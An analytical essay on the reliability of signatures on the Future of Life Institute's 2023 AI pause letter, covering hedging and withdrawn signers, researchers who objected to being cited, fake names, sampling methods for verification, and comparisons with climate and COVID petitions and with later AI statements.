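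The Future of Life Institute is unlikely to have deleted nearly 1,900 signatures in 2026. Some suspicion arose because a cached copy of the letter's page dated 23 February 2026 reportedly showed a total of 33,705. But the Institute's website showed 31,810 in copies from June 2025, December 2025 and 12 February 2026, and the letter's own page showed the same total in August. For 33,705 to have been the live total on 23 February, the Institute would have had to add 1,895 signatures in eleven days and then remove exactly the same number by August.

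The cached copy is more likely to be an older version of the page. In that case the total fell before June 2025, which would fit WIRED's figure of nearly 35,000 in 2023. The Institute has given no reason for a fall. Staff might have removed duplicates, false names or people who had changed their minds, or changed how the website counts signatures.

The total of 31,810 may also be out of date. In August 2026 the letter's page still carried an invitation to sign, but the total had not changed in fourteen months. Possibly nobody signed in that time, but it seems more likely that the Institute had stopped processing new forms for the letter or updating the counter.

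## Signers who hedged or withdrew, and researchers who objected to being cited

A verified signature did not mean that the signer agreed with the whole letter. Within a day of its release, several undisputed signers told reporters or their Twitter followers which parts they doubted. Researchers whose work the letter cited complained that it misused their findings.

### Signers who hedged

Emad Mostaque of Stability AI expressed both support and doubt as the letter came out. In WIRED's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, he said it was time to "take a pause for the good of everyone". On Twitter, he doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea. In another tweet, reproduced in ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research*, he wrote that he didn't think a pause would "do much" but had "signed in the spirit of the letter" because he wanted transparency,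 coordination and better governance. Semafor quoted him as saying that the pace of the race was "not safe" and that it was time to "take a breath, coordinate and carry on".

These statements are compatible if Mostaque wanted companies to slow down and coordinate but did not much mind whether they stopped for six months. Or he may have softened his support after seeing the reaction. Either way, he doubted the letter's central demand, which is a more serious reservation than disliking some of its wording.

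Gary Marcus expressed a much milder reservation. He told Reuters that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right", and Vice quoted this alongside Mostaque's tweet as an example of signers scrutinising their own letter. But Marcus continued to defend the letter, and according to ForkLog he spent most of a day arguing with its critics on Twitter, where he pointed out that he had long warned about existing systems repeating past biases.

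Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about threats to humanity's survival. But he supported something close to its request, because he wanted people to gain some experience of using and misusing GPT-4 before companies raced to build its successor. Mostaque, by contrast, shared the letter's concern but doubted its proposed remedy.

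Elon Musk, the most famous signer, told a technology conference in France in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to say "for the record" that labs should pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop companies working towards more powerful models either. Neither was hedging as Mostaque did, since a person can sincerely ask for something they expect others to refuse.

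### The one documented withdrawal

The British press reported that some signers had "backed out", but did not name them. The only documented case is Ken Holstein, an assistant professor of human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University. According to WIRED, he asked to have his name removed a day after signing, as scientists began to debate which demands were best to make at that moment. He still shared much of the letter's concern, telling the magazine that AI development was in a "move fast and break things" phase and that regulators might not be able to keep up.

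WIRED added Holstein's request to its story at 10:40 p.m. on Wednesday 29 March, so he had probably signed by Tuesday, before the embargo ended. WIRED did not report whether the Institute removed his name. Others may have withdrawn privately, but no second named case is known. The reports of people backing out could refer to Holstein, to hedging signers such as Mostaque, or even to Yann LeCun, who had never signed.

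The Future of Life Institute has said very little about withdrawals, and its FAQ does not mention anyone who signed and then changed their mind. It gives an address for signature corrections and "other concerns" about how a signature appears, which presumably covers withdrawals. The Institute has not published a count of withdrawals, and a deleted name leaves no trace on the page, so readers can't tell how many people backed out.

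### The researchers who objected

The letter opens by warning that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can seriously endanger society and humanity. It says "extensive research" shows this and cites twelve works in a footnote. On 31 March, Reuters reported that four experts had objected after the letter cited their work. Three of them, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The fourth was Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut.

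These four differ from signers who changed their minds, though the two groups are easy to confuse. Anyone can cite a published paper without permission, so a cited researcher has not agreed to anything. They also cannot get their name removed from the footnote by writing to say it is there in error, because the citation is accurate as a reference even if it misrepresents the work.

Bender objected that the paper had never been about AI becoming too powerful. In a tweet that Vice quoted, she listed the risks it did cover: the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of systems of oppression, damage to the information people rely on, and environmental harm from the energy the models use.

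Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), wrote in a tweet reproduced by ForkLog that one of the paper's main points was that people cause harm by claiming that language models have "human-competitive intelligence". The letter makes nearly that claim in the sentence that cites the paper. She objected that the Future of Life Institute had cited the paper while saying "the opposite of what we say".

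Mitchell, listed in the footnote as "Shmitchell", objected more to the letter as a whole. She told Reuters that it treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and set out priorities that benefited the Institute's supporters. She also found it unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

On Friday the paper's four listed authors, including Angelina McMillan-Major, issued a joint statement. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, and noted that they had proposed some of them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. According to the summary published with the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of AI come from the people and companies that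 deploy it, and regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Dori-Hacohen had co-written a 2022 paper arguing that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She also thought it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter that warned of propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it.

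Other cited researchers supported the letter. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a California non-profit, told Reuters that he stood by it because it was sensible to consider unlikely events that would be devastating.

Tegmark told the critics, through Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He added that a citation did not mean that the researchers endorsed the letter or that the Institute endorsed everything they thought.

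### Whether the citations support the sentence

Tegmark's test is reasonable, but the citation of *Stochastic Parrots* fails it. The paper's authors do not endorse the sentence that cites it and consider its description of AI harmful. Gebru objected specifically to the words "human-competitive intelligence". The best defence is that the letter later describes current systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", so the Institute probably had models like GPT-4 in mind. *Stochastic Parrots* does argue that large language models can do serious harm, and it would have been a good source for a sentence that said only that.

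The citation of Dori-Hacohen's paper is easier to defend. If AI can worsen existential threats without matching human intelligence, AI that does match it can presumably worsen them too. Her paper is therefore compatible with the sentence that cites it, and she objects mainly to the sentence's emphasis. Someone who read only the letter might think the danger began with more powerful systems, but she had argued that it was already present.

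Most of the other works fit the sentence better. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Joseph Carlsmith's paper on AI that seeks power all argue that very capable AI could be extremely dangerous. However, they are mostly about systems that did not exist in March 2023, so the letter overstates its case by saying that research has "shown" the risk rather than argued that it exists.

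The list is also less independent than "extensive research" implies. Four of the twelve works are books, including one by Tegmark and one by Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute consulted on the draft. The Institute gives a conference or journal for only three of the eight papers, and two of those three are the papers whose authors objected. Without *Stochastic Parrots*, the sentence would still have had enough support for a more modest claim. The paper was the first work readers saw in the footnote, but only because the list is alphabetical. The Institute has kept both disputed papers in the footnote.

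### The MIT survey of early signers

Struckman and Kupiec's spring 2023 survey provides the fullest evidence of what signers believed. They wrote the study for a course on applying data science and AI, and it was not peer reviewed. They later published a summary in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, and WIRED reported on the study.

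Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public. They added nearly every early signer connected with MIT, because they expected messages from their own MIT accounts to get through. They sent 143 emails asking for a 30-minute interview and offered two online forms to people without time to talk. Thirty-seven people (about 26%) contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

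Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer had expected one. Some still liked the idea, such as Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia, who thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Quite a few considered a pause unrealistic or the wrong step, and a large majority did not share the most apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter.

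Three signers had much stronger reservations. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. An anonymous signer had not read all of the letter and did not "buy into it all".

The signers mostly hoped to influence people who had not signed. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Yoshua Bengio, who helped the Institute with the letter, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, on his website, that he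 signed "to alert the public" to the need to slow the acceleration of AI development.

Vardi's remark seems less damning in the context of his full interview. He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. He also favoured regulation, and was one of three contributors who mentioned, with varying certainty, controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. The letter asks for regulators too, so "almost every line" was probably an exaggeration, or a comment on its reasoning more than its aims.

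Many of the signers' worries were close to those of the letter's critics. Signers talked about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies, and Winfield was angry about how outsourced content moderators were treated. *Stochastic Parrots* was "dismayed" at the number of computing professionals who had signed, according to a passage of its statement shared by Axbom (2023). It seems to have assumed that those people accepted the letter's outlook, when some had signed despite it.

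### How far the survey can be trusted

The survey is good evidence that some early signers seriously disagreed with the letter, but poor evidence of how common this was. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Their sample over-represented MIT, and they contacted only early signers, many of whom the Institute had invited personally. The tens of thousands of people who found the web form later may have been more enthusiastic or read the letter less carefully.

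About three-quarters of the people emailed for the study did not contribute. Signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, which would make disagreement look more common than it was, but embarrassed signers may just as easily have stayed silent. The study also reports its main findings in phrases such as "almost none" and "very few" instead of counts, and it includes an interview with a former Microsoft executive who had not signed the letter.

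Timing is another problem, because almost all the contributions that the students quote date from 20 April to 8 May, at least three weeks after the letter became public. By then no major lab had announced a pause, so it was easier for contributors to say they had never expected one. They also read and approved how the students represented them, which protects against misquotation but gave them a chance to tidy up their reasons afterwards.

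### What a signature commits a person to

Critics can reasonably argue that signatures given on these terms misrepresent the signers. The letter uses "we" throughout, and the wording on its signing form, "demonstrate your support for this open letter", doesn't mention partial support. News organisations then reported that the signers were calling for a pause. A reader who took Baeza-Yates's name on the list to mean that he thought a pause was the right request would have been wrong.

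The opposing view is that people who sign a joint text normally agree with it on balance, since few could sign a long one if they had to accept every sentence. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told Struckman and Kupiec that "you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this". He had weighed it up and found that he shared the letter's overall sentiment. The Future of Life Institute took the same view, writing in its FAQ that not all signers "agree with us a hundred percent" and "that's OK". It did not think full consensus was possible on such difficult questions.

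This second view is more convincing for most of the documented cases. Stone, Marcus and Musk all supported slowing down, whatever they thought of the letter's reasoning or its chances of success. The view is less convincing for Baeza-Yates, who rejected both the request and the reasons for it, or for the person who had not read the whole text. Mostaque falls somewhere in between. It is fair to expect signers to support at least a letter's main request, which here was a pause, as the Institute stated in the first line.

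While some signers agreed with rather little of the letter, one forum user who liked much of it refused to sign because it called for governments to impose a moratorium.

Baeza-Yates also said the letter had "a potential for public impact" because of its main signers. If others reasoned the same way, the famous names attracted signatures from people who had doubts about the text, and the signatures were not all independent judgements. False names near the top of a list are therefore a concern, because they could attract real signatures too. There is no evidence that anyone signed because of Altman's or Gates's entry, and both were visible only briefly.

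The survey supports a weaker claim than the letter's. Every signer whom Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought that AI development was moving too fast or with too little restraint. A reader could fairly infer this from an early expert's signature, but not that the expert feared human extinction or thought six months was the right length for a pause.

The Institute was right that signers need not agree completely, but it benefited when readers assumed they did. In the same answer, it said it was glad many of the world's leading AI scientists had signed. It could have let signers add a sentence of their own, which would have shown Mostaque's reservation beside his name.

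Some signers of later letters have explained their positions separately. The Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition" on developing AI far more capable than humans until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. Russell signed it and wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as CBS News reported. He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, a milder demand than many readers would infer from "prohibition".

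## How critics used the false names against signature counts

Few of the letter's well-known critics based their case on the false names. Vice reported in its second sentence that some notable signatures were fake, but the researchers it quoted raised objections that did not depend on the signatures. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face called the letter "essentially misdirection" because it drew attention to hypothetical harms instead of present ones. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter's exaggerations would lead companies to lock down their models, which would make real security risks harder to address. The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) also summed up the critics' case as hype and the misuse of an academic paper.

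Most of the critics who used the false names against the letter's signature count were anonymous and argued briefly. Critics of earlier petitions on climate change and COVID-19 had made the same arguments more fully, so those disputes help show how strong the arguments are.

### Who reported the false names and who argued from them

The bluntest critics were the AI workers who told Gorrell that they trusted none of the list. They were also "shocked" to see some of the names, so they may have doubted the list partly because it did not match what they knew of their colleagues' opinions. Gorrell did not adopt their conclusion, and then reported which famous signatures Reuters had confirmed and which Max Tegmark had vouched for.

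Most reporters who mentioned the false names drew no conclusion about the other signatures. Semafor described Evan Sharp, a co-founder of Pinterest, and Rachel Bronson, president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as "apparent signatories". The Guardian reported the false names along with complaints from the cited researchers and reports of signers backing out, but still gave the total as more than 1,800.

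The false names became more prominent as other outlets retold the story. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* repeated The Guardian's account and put the fakes in the headline. Republic World's *Letter signed by Elon Musk & others demanding pause on AI research* (2023) went further, reporting that several people had withdrawn their support after learning that some signatures might not be authentic. No known case supports this, since Ken Holstein, the only signer known to have withdrawn, gave a different reason.

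Some of the harshest comments on the missing checks came from forum users who wanted AI development to slow down. One called it "especially egregious" to accept names without personal verification and predicted it would worsen the backlash. Another offered to help the Institute check names. These users worried about how opponents would use the false names, but did not conclude that the real signatures were worthless.

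The false names seem to have played little part in arguments about later AI letters. The Decoder alluded to the pause letter in its headline on the Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but introduced the statement through well-known signers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In July 2026, two large letters appeared within four days. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reported that 235 companies had signed one in favour of openly downloadable models, and that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies had signed the other, which asked for ways to slow automated AI research. He discussed the letters' requests and which company was missing from the first, but did not question whether the signatures were real.

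The letters also attracted mockery, including a July parody called "Open Letter on Open Letters". In August Sat Singh, who writes the newsletter Sunshine FM, joked that the first ten signers of a letter can agree on a demand and the next hundred on a principle, but the next thousand can agree only that somebody should look into it. This criticism of signature counts applies even if every name is genuine, because an organiser can raise the total by making the text vaguer. It fits the pause letter less well, because the letter's central demand was specific and many people signed despite doubting it.

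### Whether a few false names discredit the rest

The AI workers' distrust was reasonable on the night of 28 March 2023. Outsiders had no quick way to tell which of a thousand names were false, and they lost nothing by waiting a day before believing any of them. But an individual name could be checked by asking the person, and once Reuters had confirmed Elon Musk's signature and Mila had confirmed Bengio's, the fake Altman entry was no longer a reason to doubt either.

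Anthony Aguirre said in a Bloomberg story that Carrier Management republished that the Institute had independently verified the top signatories, but that "doing so for the whole list exceeds our capacity". Most of the 1,100 or so people then on the list had therefore, at best, confirmed an email address.

An ordinary signature was unverified but probably genuine. Journalists and forum users noticed false entries for five famous people and one film character, about 0.5% of 1,100 signatures. The true share was higher if anyone entered a false name that nobody recognised. But pranksters have much more reason to enter Altman's name than an obscure lecturer's, so the share of false entries was probably highest among famous names, which reporters and the Institute's staff also checked most closely.

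### Estimating how many names are false

Critics are often right that false names inflate a total by an unknown amount, but an unknown amount isn't necessarily large. The Institute has not published an error rate for the 31,810 names it counts on the pause letter. Tax Research UK's *The Great Barrington Declaration isn't too worried about who makes the declaration* (2020), a blog post about a petition against COVID-19 lockdowns, points out entries for "Dr Barnard Castle" and the serial killer Harold Shipman, then offers a guess that the real number of signers is "very much smaller than claimed". A few such entries show that the form accepted joke names, but not that most of the well over 100,000 names on the list are false.

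The Institute could settle the question by checking a random sample. Aguirre's point about capacity is a good reason not to contact everyone, but a few hundred people would be enough. Staff would draw 300 of the published names at random, find contact details without relying on the form, and ask each person whether they had signed.

Suppose all 300 say yes. If a share *p* of the whole list is false, the chance of drawing 300 names with no false ones is about (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, that is 0.99^300, or roughly 5%. If more than 1% of the list were false, a sample with no false names would be even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the false share is about 1%, or 318 names on this list.

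If 6 of the 300 had not signed, the best estimate would be 2%, or 636 names. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty of a proportion, would be about 0.9% to 4.3%.

Getting 300 answers would be difficult. In the MIT study of early signers, Struckman and Kupiec received contributions from about 26% of the people they emailed. At that rate, 300 messages would get about 78 answers, and the result would be much less precise even if every answer was yes.

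| Result of checking 300 random names | Answers | Estimated share of false names (95%) | Number out of 31,810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers, none false | 300 | At most about 1% | At most about 318 |
| Everyone answers, 6 false | 300 | About 0.9% to 4.3% | Roughly 290 to 1,370 |
| 26% answer, none false | 78 | At most about 3.8% | At most about 1,200 |

The last row also assumes that the people who answer are typical of everyone on the list, which is doubtful because invented people do not answer emails. If 5% of the list were false, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 false names. If none of those produced a reply while 78 real signers did, the Institute would find no fakes and announce an upper bound of 3.8%, which is below the true rate.

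Staff could write to about 1,150 people to get 300 answers, but a larger sample would not remove the bias from people who don't reply. It would be better to keep the sample small and follow up on everyone who did not reply, for example by phoning their employer or looking for a public statement. Staff should then report the unresolved cases separately. If 270 people confirmed their signatures, 6 denied signing and 24 could not be traced, between 2% and 10% of the sample would be false, before allowing for sampling error. It would also make sense to sample the hundreds of names with no occupation separately, because they are the hardest to trace.

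An easier method is to compare a list with what the same people have said elsewhere. In a 2010 post on the climate science blog RealClimate, researchers defended a study that had sorted 1,372 researchers by their views on human-caused climate change. Only three fell into both the convinced and the unconvinced groups, and two of these had unwittingly added themselves to a statement they did not support. A similar comparison would have caught Yann LeCun's false signature on the pause letter, since he publicly opposed it. But this method misses false signatures in the names of people who have never taken a public position, so it gives only a minimum number of errors.

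Even a fairly large number of false names would probably not change the headline figure much. More than 1,810 names, or 5.7% of the list, would have to be false before the total fell below 30,000. The first week's figure of 30,000 was more open to criticism because it counted submitted forms rather than published names.

### What careless checking says about the organiser

A more personal argument is that an organiser who does not check names can't be trusted on anything else. The British journalist Nafeez Ahmed made a version of it about the Great Barrington Declaration, the petition that Tax Research UK mocked. Three scientists wrote it in October 2020 at a meeting hosted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a libertarian think tank. They opposed lockdowns and wanted to protect the most vulnerable while immunity built up in everyone else.

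Ahmed (2020), in *Climate Science Denial Network Behind Great Barrington Declaration*, described signing as a medical and public health scientist under the name "Mad Scientist", with a false Harvard doctorate. He received an automated email confirming his signature. When he asked AIER how it checked credentials, he got no answer. He concluded that the lack of vetting made the declaration "less a genuinely independent scientific enterprise, than a propaganda project".

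This goes too far, because a careless form is evidence of a careless or hurried organiser, but sincere people also build bad websites. Jeffrey Tucker, AIER's editorial director, told the Washington Examiner (2020) that AIER had put the site together in a day. Ahmed also reported on AIER's funding, which is better evidence about its independence and would matter just as much if AIER had checked every signature. Ahmed was more careful in his comments to the same newspaper. He accepted that the declaration reflected the opinions of 38 distinguished scientists and that people should debate their claims, and objected only to AIER's claim that thousands more supported them. His test of the form fully supports that narrower objection.

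The Future of Life Institute can say in its defence that it corrected its mistake quickly. According to Carrier Management, a spokesperson for the Center for Humane Technology, whose director had signed the letter, told Bloomberg that a person now had to review new signatures before they appeared. One forum user thought the Institute should have done this from the start but was satisfied that it had "course-corrected".

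This answers the charge that the Institute didn't care, but critics could still argue that it should have expected false signatures. By 2023 at least three well-known petitions had had the same problem, and the Institute had been collecting signatures privately for weeks before the problems with the public form. The lapse was especially awkward because the Institute was asking AI labs to submit to rigorous outside audits, though flaws in its signature form don't affect whether such audits are a good idea.

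The Institute's carelessness matters most for claims on which readers have to rely on the Institute, such as the total number of signatures and whether a particular signature was verified. Readers can confirm Bengio's signature independently, because he has explained it on his own website.

Organisers make the problem worse when they can't or won't explain an error. In September 2025, Times Higher Education's *Academics say names added to Israel-Gaza letter ‘without consent’* reported that a group called Scholars for Truth About Genocide had listed academics who said they had never agreed to sign its letter. The group removed the sociologist Nathan Kalman-Lamb's name, but he said he had received no explanation of how it got there. The Institute at least admitted that people had added false names to the pause letter and said how it thought this had happened.

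### Three earlier lists

The Oregon Petition of 1998 urged the United States to reject the Kyoto accord on greenhouse gases. Its organiser, the chemist Arthur Robinson, mailed out forms and had collected about 15,000 signatures when environmental groups questioned dozens of them. The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998) reported that the list included a Perry Mason, a Michael J. Fox and, twice, Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls. Robinson admitted that Halliwell's entry was fake and said that, with thousands of signatures, there was "no way of filtering out a fake".

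The critics were right about Halliwell but perhaps wrong about some of the others. In a reply that a blogger reposted as *Explanation* (2007), the petition's organisers wrote that they had removed her name but that Perry Mason was a real signer with a doctorate in chemistry. The organisers are not neutral, but many people share a name with somebody famous. A signer's listed employer is usually a better clue than the name. The pause letter's John Wick signature was obviously false because it listed his employer as The Continental, the hotel in the films.

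The organisers later reported that they had verified 95% of the signers, according to Encyclopedia.pub, but did not explain how. They also accepted signatures only by post to limit fraud, although Halliwell's fake entry had arrived on one of Robinson's posted forms. Scientific American contacted a random sample of 30 people on the list, and six said they would not sign the petition again, PolitiFact reported. Thirty people are too few for a precise estimate, and a signer who has changed their mind is not a fake, but the sample was still better evidence of the petition's support than the jokes about the Spice Girls.

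In November 2019 the journal BioScience published a warning of a climate emergency with the names of 11,258 scientists. Global News' *‘Mickey Mouse’ scratched from 11,000 scientists declaring global climate crisis* (2019) reported that the organisers at Oregon State University later removed 34 names, including "Micky Mouse" of an institute for the blind in Namibia and Albus Dumbledore, headmaster in the Harry Potter books. Most of the 34 were duplicates, so at most 16 were false or otherwise invalid, about 0.14% of the list. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the university had tried to screen the names before publication but missed a few.

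The New American's *“Climate Emergency” Warning Exposed as Fraud* drew a much stronger conclusion. The magazine also complained that many signers were not scientists, listing a Turkish mathematician, a Finnish engineer and a student among others. Signing under one's real name and occupation is not fraud, though it is fair to ask whether a mathematician's opinion on the climate should count. Removing 34 of more than 11,000 names did not meaningfully change the level of support. The organisers may have missed some less obvious fakes, as the Institute may have on the pause letter.

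The Independent found dozens of fake names on the Great Barrington Declaration, including "Dr Johnny Fartpants". Tucker gave the Washington Examiner an estimate of "perhaps 250 total", or a false positive rate of 0.1%. That count and rate are roughly consistent with the 171,000 or so signatures Ahmed had counted at around the same time. But most of the joke names that journalists quoted belonged to supposed doctors and professors. If all 250 fakes were in the two expert categories, which then held just over 16,000 people, they would make up about 1.5% of the signatures that gave the declaration its authority.

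Tucker did not say how he arrived at 250. It may be only the number of fakes his colleagues had found, which would exclude names less obviously false than "Mad Scientist". Outsiders could soon no longer check, because the organisers made the signatures private, PolitiFact reported.

### Whether people apply the argument evenly

The people who attacked these lists were mostly opponents of the cause. Environmental groups scrutinised the Oregon Petition, and Global News wrote that climate sceptics were "quick to pounce" on the name Mickey Mouse in 2019. Most organisers blamed outsiders for the false names. Robinson blamed pranksters, AIER blamed supporters of lockdowns, and the Future of Life Institute blamed malicious people who had found its form early. Only Oregon State University attributed them to its own administrative error.

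Drugmand (2020), in *A Right-Wing Think Tank Is Behind the Controversial Great Barrington Declaration*, compared the declaration's fake names with those on the Oregon Petition but did not mention the 2019 climate warning, which had listed Mickey Mouse a year earlier. She was sceptical of the declaration's claim that fewer than 1% of its signatures were fake. Yet she repeated a claim from the website of a rival statement, the John Snow Memorandum, that all of its roughly 6,400 signatures had been vetted, and did not say how. The memorandum may well have had better checks, but she scrutinised the list she agreed with much less. The Grantham Research Institute, a climate research centre at the London School of Economics, also linked the declaration to the Oregon Petition, citing the petition's fake signers.

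People on both sides of the climate debate have also complained about signers' qualifications. Tuquero (2023), in *Did 1,609 scientists sign a declaration saying ‘there is no climate emergency’?*, found engineers, lawyers, economists and people who had died among the declaration's signers. The New American made a similar complaint about the 2019 warning, although Tuquero's verdict, "not quite", was milder.

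These examples can't show how common such double standards are, because they come from disputes in which both sides were already looking for faults. The pause letter is a partial exception. Some of the first people to criticize its signature checks shared the concerns it raised about AI, which makes their criticism more persuasive.

Even when the argument is applied evenly, some lists are more reliable than others. Oregon State University screened its names beforehand and published the number it removed afterwards, so it deserves more trust than AIER, which let Ahmed confirm his own credentials and then hid the list. The Future of Life Institute falls between them because it began to review new names within a day and still displays the list, but has never said how many false entries it deleted.

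Even a fully verified list of signatures would not show how many experts agree with a letter. John Cook, who studies science denial, told Drugmand that the Great Barrington Declaration relied on a "magnified minority", a long list of names that gives an impression of wide support when most relevant experts disagree. The NCSE, an American organisation that supports science teaching, similarly called lists of signatories "poor substitutes for real data". The same problem applies to the pause letter, whose total doesn't include the AI researchers who read it and decided not to sign. According to Snopes, the Oregon Petition had 31,487 signatures in October 2016, only 323 fewer than the pause letter's 31,810, so the number of signatures alone cannot explain why someone would find one total impressive and the other meaningless.

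## How later AI letters checked their signatures

### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Bill Gates, whose signatures on the pause letter were fake, did sign this one. So did Emad Mostaque, who had doubted the pause letter's main demand. Meyer reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, thought "people might object to small details" in a longer statement.

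Before the letter's launch, CAIS set up a system that emailed a link to each signer's work address and treated a signature as valid only after the signer had used the link. Staff also decided whether each signer met a bar for publication. Someone helping the organisers explained on a forum that the letter would carry more authority if every name met that bar, but did not say that the false names on the pause letter had prompted any of these measures.

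Some genuine signers were lost because they never confirmed by email, so the organisers made the message more noticeable and warned people on the form to expect it. Others used addresses that did not clearly belong to the person named, and staff had to check those separately. Anyone who used the link too late reached a page where CAIS apologised, asked them to try again and called confirmation "an important aspect of maintaining signatory integrity".

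Checking signatures also took time. A forum user complained that the list had barely grown since the launch and that public attention would soon fade, and suggested bringing in volunteers. The helper replied that a team was working around the clock and would publish all the noteworthy names within days, but accepted that perhaps CAIS should have hired more people. The delay probably did little harm to the statement, because the signatures that made the news were ready on the first day. It mattered more to a professor who signed that afternoon and could not find their name on the list. The organisers had not told signers to expect a wait, and added a line about it only after the complaint.

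CAIS also labelled each published signer as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is in the first group and Altman is in the second. Martin Hellman and Joseph Sifakis, who won Turing Awards for work outside AI, are also in the second. Critics of climate petitions often complained about signers' qualifications, and the labels address that complaint. Both the labels and the bar for publication depend on the judgement of CAIS's staff, and supporters who fell below the bar are not listed.

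### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute let anyone sign its call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the total grew much faster than the pause letter's. The Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of the release on 22 October 2025. It puts the total at "almost 65,000" by the end of the month, although its headline says "over".

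Reading 15,000 entries at 30 seconds each would take 125 hours. A team of 16 could do that in about eight hours, but it seems more likely that the running total included names nobody had reviewed yet. That would be consistent with the Future of Life Institute's promise of a human review for every signature it publishes. Some of the names may also have been ready before the release, since the Institute's website dates the statement 22 September, a month earlier.

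The platform behind the statement's website asks signers to judge whether other signers are real, using the details those people gave and any social media accounts they linked. This helps with the shortage of staff because the number of checkers grows with the number of names. Signers also compare each other's prominence, and the names they rate most notable tend to rise to the top of the list.

To combine the judgements on authenticity, the platform uses an algorithm based on one that Kumar and colleagues published in 2016. Their method gives every person two scores. *Goodness* measures how far others trust that person, and *fairness* measures how reliable the person is when rating others. If *w*(*u*, *v*) is the rating that *u* gives *v*, from −1 for certainly fake to +1 for certainly real, then:

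- *g*(*v*) = the average of *f*(*u*) × *w*(*u*, *v*) over everyone who rated *v*
- *f*(*u*) = 1 − the average of |*w*(*u*, *v*) − *g*(*v*)| / 2 over everyone whom *u* rated

The fairness and goodness scores depend on each other, so a computer recalculates them in turn until they settle. If two signers with a fairness of 0.9 rate an entry as fake and a prankster with a fairness of 0.3 rates it as real, the entry's goodness is (−0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3) / 3, or −0.5, and a filter set at zero would drop it. The prankster's fairness would then fall in the next round because that rating was far from the entry's goodness.

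This works well for famous names, because some of the thousands of raters probably know the person's views, but it adds little for unknown ones. Pranksters could also vouch for one another, and the fairness score would flag them only if they had rated enough of the same entries as honest signers. It is unclear how heavily the organisers relied on these ratings in 2025.

People could also sign through Ekō, an organisation that runs online campaigns. In a forum post titled *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) tentatively guessed that this route involved less checking, protected privacy and fed into the same total. Ekō's signatures do count towards the total, which the front page of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives as 71,390, "including 5,000 from the same petition by Ekō".

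There is no confirmation that Ekō checked signatures less strictly. A commenter under plex's post described one version of the petition as for people who wanted their name to be public, which suggests that the other version kept names private. If Ekō's was the private one, outsiders can't inspect those signatures and other signers can't rate them, even if Ekō checks them itself. Even if all 5,000 were false, the total would fall by only 7%, to 66,390.

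The Future of Life Institute's main website listed 134,015 signatures in both February and June 2026, but the statement's own page still showed 71,390 in July. The page was probably displaying an old count, since 71,390 is about what one would expect for November 2025, shortly after the total reached 65,000. If so, the figure of 5,000 from Ekō is also out of date, and Ekō may account for much of the later growth. The Institute has not explained the difference.

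### The hidden count

On the same website, the Institute shows the word "Hidden" in place of a signature total for the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. It gives no reason, but the reason may be mundane. One of its 2023 letters has "Closed" in the same place, and both words look like standard settings for a letter's entry.

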